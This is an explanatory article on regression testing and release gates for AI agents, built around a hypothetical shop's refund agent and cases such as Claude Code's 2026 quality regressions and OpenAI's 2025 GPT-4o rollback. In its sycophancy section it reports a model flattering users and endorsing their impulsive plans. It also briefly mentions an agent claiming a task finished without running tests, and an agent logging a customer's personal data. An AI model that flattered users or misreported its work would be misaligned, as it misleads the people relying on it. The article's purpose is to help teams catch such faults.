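In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend much smaller evals. They advise teams to pick one recent mistake, such as declaring a task finished without running the tests, and write an eval for that single action. When the eval fails, a developer knows immediately what went wrong, which they couldn't tell from a two-point fall on a large benchmark.

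Mullen and Gunderman would wait to build evals until the agent is good enough for its developers to use in their own work, while Anthropic recommends starting early. Waiting makes sense for a coding agent, whose developers use it all day. The shop's engineers rarely return lamps, so they would notice far fewer faults by using their agent themselves.

They also advise against blocking a change because of one failed run, since the result may be noise. They run tests in batches and watch pass rates over time. This avoids false alarms, but a trend appears only after several batches, and by then a bad change may have reached customers. Repeated trials before release would let the shop block a change without relying on a single run.

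### Replaying part of an incident

A failure in production is often hard to reproduce because the model may act differently the next time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records every model call, tool call and routing choice the agent makes. A developer can then rerun some of these steps with new code while the system supplies the recorded results for the rest.

Suppose the agent once confused the order number with the price and requested a refund of $1,042 for order L-1042. The shop has since added a $100 limit to its refund tool. To test the fix, it would replay the model's recorded request against the new tool and check that the tool rejects it. This needs no new model call, so it is practical to run on every change.

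Chawla and Koul tested the method on six simulated incidents, including a refund based on an order number. For all six, the test failed the faulty code and passed both the repair and harmless edits. A simpler method that replays every step, including the tool's old result, couldn't distinguish the repaired tool from the faulty one because it never ran the new code.

They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, and 110 of them didn't change what the tool did with the recorded input. This is a limit of the method, since a recording of a $1,042 request can't show whether the tool also refuses a $101 request.

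The evidence is modest because the models in these incidents were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents along with their repairs and tests. Replaying an old request tests only the code around the model, so the shop still has to run live trials to find out whether a new prompt stops the model from confusing the two numbers.

### Reporting by group of related tasks

A new model can score higher overall and still fail on items the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models on judging search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the items wrong that the older model had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this change from right to wrong a "negative flip".

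An agent's result on a single task may flip by chance, so it helps to look at groups of related tasks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) did this for four changes to a coding agent, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A program sorted the tasks into groups of 5 to 19 in which the old version of the agent had worked in similar ways and mostly got the same result.

| Change | Old score | New score | Groups that got worse |
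|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last change raised the score by almost 25 points, yet a fifth of the groups got worse. Some of these declines are probably noise, because Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure than before. Their way of forming groups adds to the problem, because a group in which the old version passed every task can't improve, and one random failure makes it look worse.

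The shop can avoid this by defining its groups before it sees any results, for example as refunds, refusals, cancellations, complaints and linked orders.

An overall pass rate can hide a large regression in one part of an agent. Zhang and colleagues disabled seven parts of their ordering agent one at a time. For six of the parts, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the group of tests for the disabled part fell by 25 to 91 points. They had written each group to test that part, so a large drop there was expected, but someone watching only the overall rate could easily have dismissed the change as noise.

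Developers rarely know which groups of tasks a change affects, so they usually can't save money by running only those groups. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that in ordinary software a developer can often trace which tests use the changed code, but can't tell from a change to an agent which tasks it affects.

Muse and colleagues tried to predict the affected groups by running one to four tasks from each. Their ranking was better than a random order for all four changes. But at four tasks per group, it required 208 to 240 of the 500 tasks. With only 50 tasks, the shop might as well run them all.

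### A release gate for fifty tasks

A release gate is a rule that allows or blocks a change based on eval results. Suppose the unchanged agent passes each of the 50 regression tasks 98% of the time. If the shop runs each task once and blocks the release on any failure, all 50 will pass only 36% of the time (0.98^50), so the gate would block 64% of harmless changes. Engineers would soon start to override it.

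The shop could run every task three times and fail a task only if at least two trials fail. That cuts false alarms to about 6%, but a task whose pass rate has fallen to 70% would fail at least two trials only 22% of the time, so the gate would usually miss it.

It works better to treat a first failure as a reason to look more closely. In this version, any task that fails at least once gets 20 fresh trials, and the gate blocks the release if three or more of those fail:

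| Rule | Trials if nothing has changed | False alarms | Chance of catching a task that fell to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, any failure blocks | 50 | 64% | 30% |
| Three trials, two failures block | 150 | 6% | 22% |
| Three trials, then a retest after any failure | About 210 | 2% | 63% |
| Five trials, then a retest after any failure | About 350 | 3% | 80% |

The retest makes the gate more sensitive and less prone to false alarms because the extra trials go to the few tasks that look suspicious. As with promotion, only the new trials count in the second round.

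Small declines are still hard to detect. If a change lowers the pass rates of five related tasks to 90% each, the last rule catches at least one of them only about half the time. The calculations also assume that trials are independent. An overloaded test database would violate that assumption and could cause many false alarms at once.

The shop has to recalculate these figures as the suite grows. With 200 tasks, the rule based on two failures in three would block 21% of harmless changes.

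Some failures should block the release without a retest. Song sets a target of 100% for safety rules and at least 95% for quality. Five trials of one task are too few to test the 100% target, because an agent that skips the identity check one time in ten still passes all five 59% of the time. The shop should therefore apply the identity rule to every trial that involves a refund. If 30 tasks involve refunds, five trials of each give 150 chances to catch a skipped check, and an agent that skips it 2% of the time will be caught in 95% of releases.

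Jarmak notes that benchmark research supports running repeated trials but doesn't show that a company's own gate predicts how reliable its agent will be in production. The company can at least test whether the gate behaves as calculated.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured how often a regression gate for a business-analysis agent raised false alarms, using the logs of 1,136 users. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, partly because a few heavy users could shift the result. Grouping the data by user and adjusting the thresholds lowered the rate to 4.5%.

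Ren and Ahn then planted faults in the logs. Their gate had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 percentage points in the failure rate. Only 3.6% of answers normally failed, so the rate had to almost double before the gate would reliably detect the change.

The shop can do the same by sending both its unchanged agent and a deliberately broken one through the gate several times.

### What to run and when

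Checks that don't call a model can run on every change. Zhang and colleagues run 225 such checks in 2.4 seconds, while a typical live conversation with their agent takes 73 seconds. In the shop, such checks would cover the refund limit, the payment tool and the replayed incidents.

Live trials cost more. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a trial, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Refund conversations are much shorter than the complex runs behind those prices, but the shop still wouldn't want to pay for hundreds of trials after every minor edit.

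| When | What runs | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Checks without a model, including replayed incidents | Any failure |
| Changes to the prompt, tools or model | Also one live trial of every regression task | A forbidden action, such as a refund without an identity check |
| Every night | Three trials of every regression task on the live version | Nothing, but someone investigates any group that is falling |
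| Before a release | Five trials of every regression task with retests, plus the capability suite | The release gate |

The nightly run is meant to catch changes that nobody at the shop made, such as an update by the model's provider. It also builds up evidence, since a week of runs gives 21 trials per task.

Even a small edit to an agent's instructions is worth testing with a live run. In an invented example from Anthropic, someone shortens a coding agent's instruction file and removes a line against logging full responses. The line looks redundant because another safeguard already keeps fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. But the agent then logs an untagged free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. The safeguard lets this through, but an eval from earlier work catches it.

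The suite in that example runs on every configuration change and every night. It tries each task once and requires all of them to pass, although Anthropic says a suite of 20 to 50 tasks may need a lower threshold. A lower threshold is probably necessary, because even with only 20 tasks that each pass 98% of the time, about a third of harmless changes would fail.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate changes:

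| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
| A prompt line limiting the length of messages | April 16 | April 20 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evals nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

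The evals did measure the effect of the first change before its release. Claude Code has a setting for the model's reasoning effort. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and the company eventually reversed the change. A trial with a small share of users could have shown whether they would accept the loss of intelligence in return for speed. A larger suite couldn't have shown that, though it might have measured the loss more precisely.

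The second change contained a bug that no test reproduced. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The bug probably also made customers reach their usage limits faster than expected.

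The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty code and all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

A better suite could have caught this one. The design specified a one-hour threshold, so an obvious test would move the clock forward 61 minutes, send at least two messages, and check that the newer reasoning was still there. One message wouldn't be enough, because deleting the old reasoning once was intended. The test could be a state check that needs no model. The shop should write a similar task in which a customer passes the identity check, leaves, and comes back the next morning to finish the refund.

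The third failure came from a suite that was too narrow. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a prompt line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Its evals showed no regression over several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line immediately.

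Anthropic doesn't say how many trials it ran. With enough evals, one will show a 3% drop by chance, though a drop in both models is better evidence than a drop in one. Running the broader set before release might well have caught the problem, if it included enough trials. A regression suite of easy tasks might have missed it, because a small general loss of ability shows up mainly on tasks that the agent only sometimes passes, so the shop should also run its capability suite before a release.

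Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite of evals for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and have more of its staff use the public version. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence.

### A quality that nobody tested

OpenAI had already learned that a gradual rollout can fail too. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

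OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The offline evals generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

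None of the evals OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. A list of promised behaviours would have exposed this gap. A suite could have included cases where users describe a bad plan and ask for approval. It would also have needed cases with good plans, so that the model didn't learn to object to everything.

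The trial with real users didn't help because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreeable ones. Approval ratings can therefore rise as the fault gets worse. OpenAI suspects the training had the same weakness, since the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Each part of the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the combination may have caused the problem.

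OpenAI has since added sycophancy evals to its release process and says it will block launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. The shop could make the same mistake with customer ratings, because an agent that gives every angry customer a refund would probably get excellent ones.

### After the release

Some faults will reach customers however good the suite is, so the shop should release a new version to a small share of them first. If those customers have 100 conversations a day and a fault appears in 1% of them, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within three days.

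That helps only if something detects the fault. Live use usually has no known correct final state to compare with, but many transcript rules don't need one. The shop can run the same code it uses in its tests to verify that every real refund came after an identity check.

Other signals from live use are harder to interpret. Ren and Ahn found that users returned within seven days after 79.1% of failed sessions, compared with 60.4% of successful ones. A team that took return visits as a sign of satisfaction would have counted these failures as successes. Ren and Ahn found that repeated requests were a clearer signal. The user's next session repeated the earlier request 38.6% of the time after a failed session, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. The shop could watch for customers who write again about the same order.

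User reports are sparse and lean towards severe problems, as Anthropic notes, but they can reveal things that nobody thought to measure. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

Each confirmed fault should then become a regression task. Anthropic suggests tracking how long each conversion takes and comparing how many regressions the suite catches with how many turn up in production. If customers keep finding most of them, the shop should check which kinds of conversation its tasks leave out.
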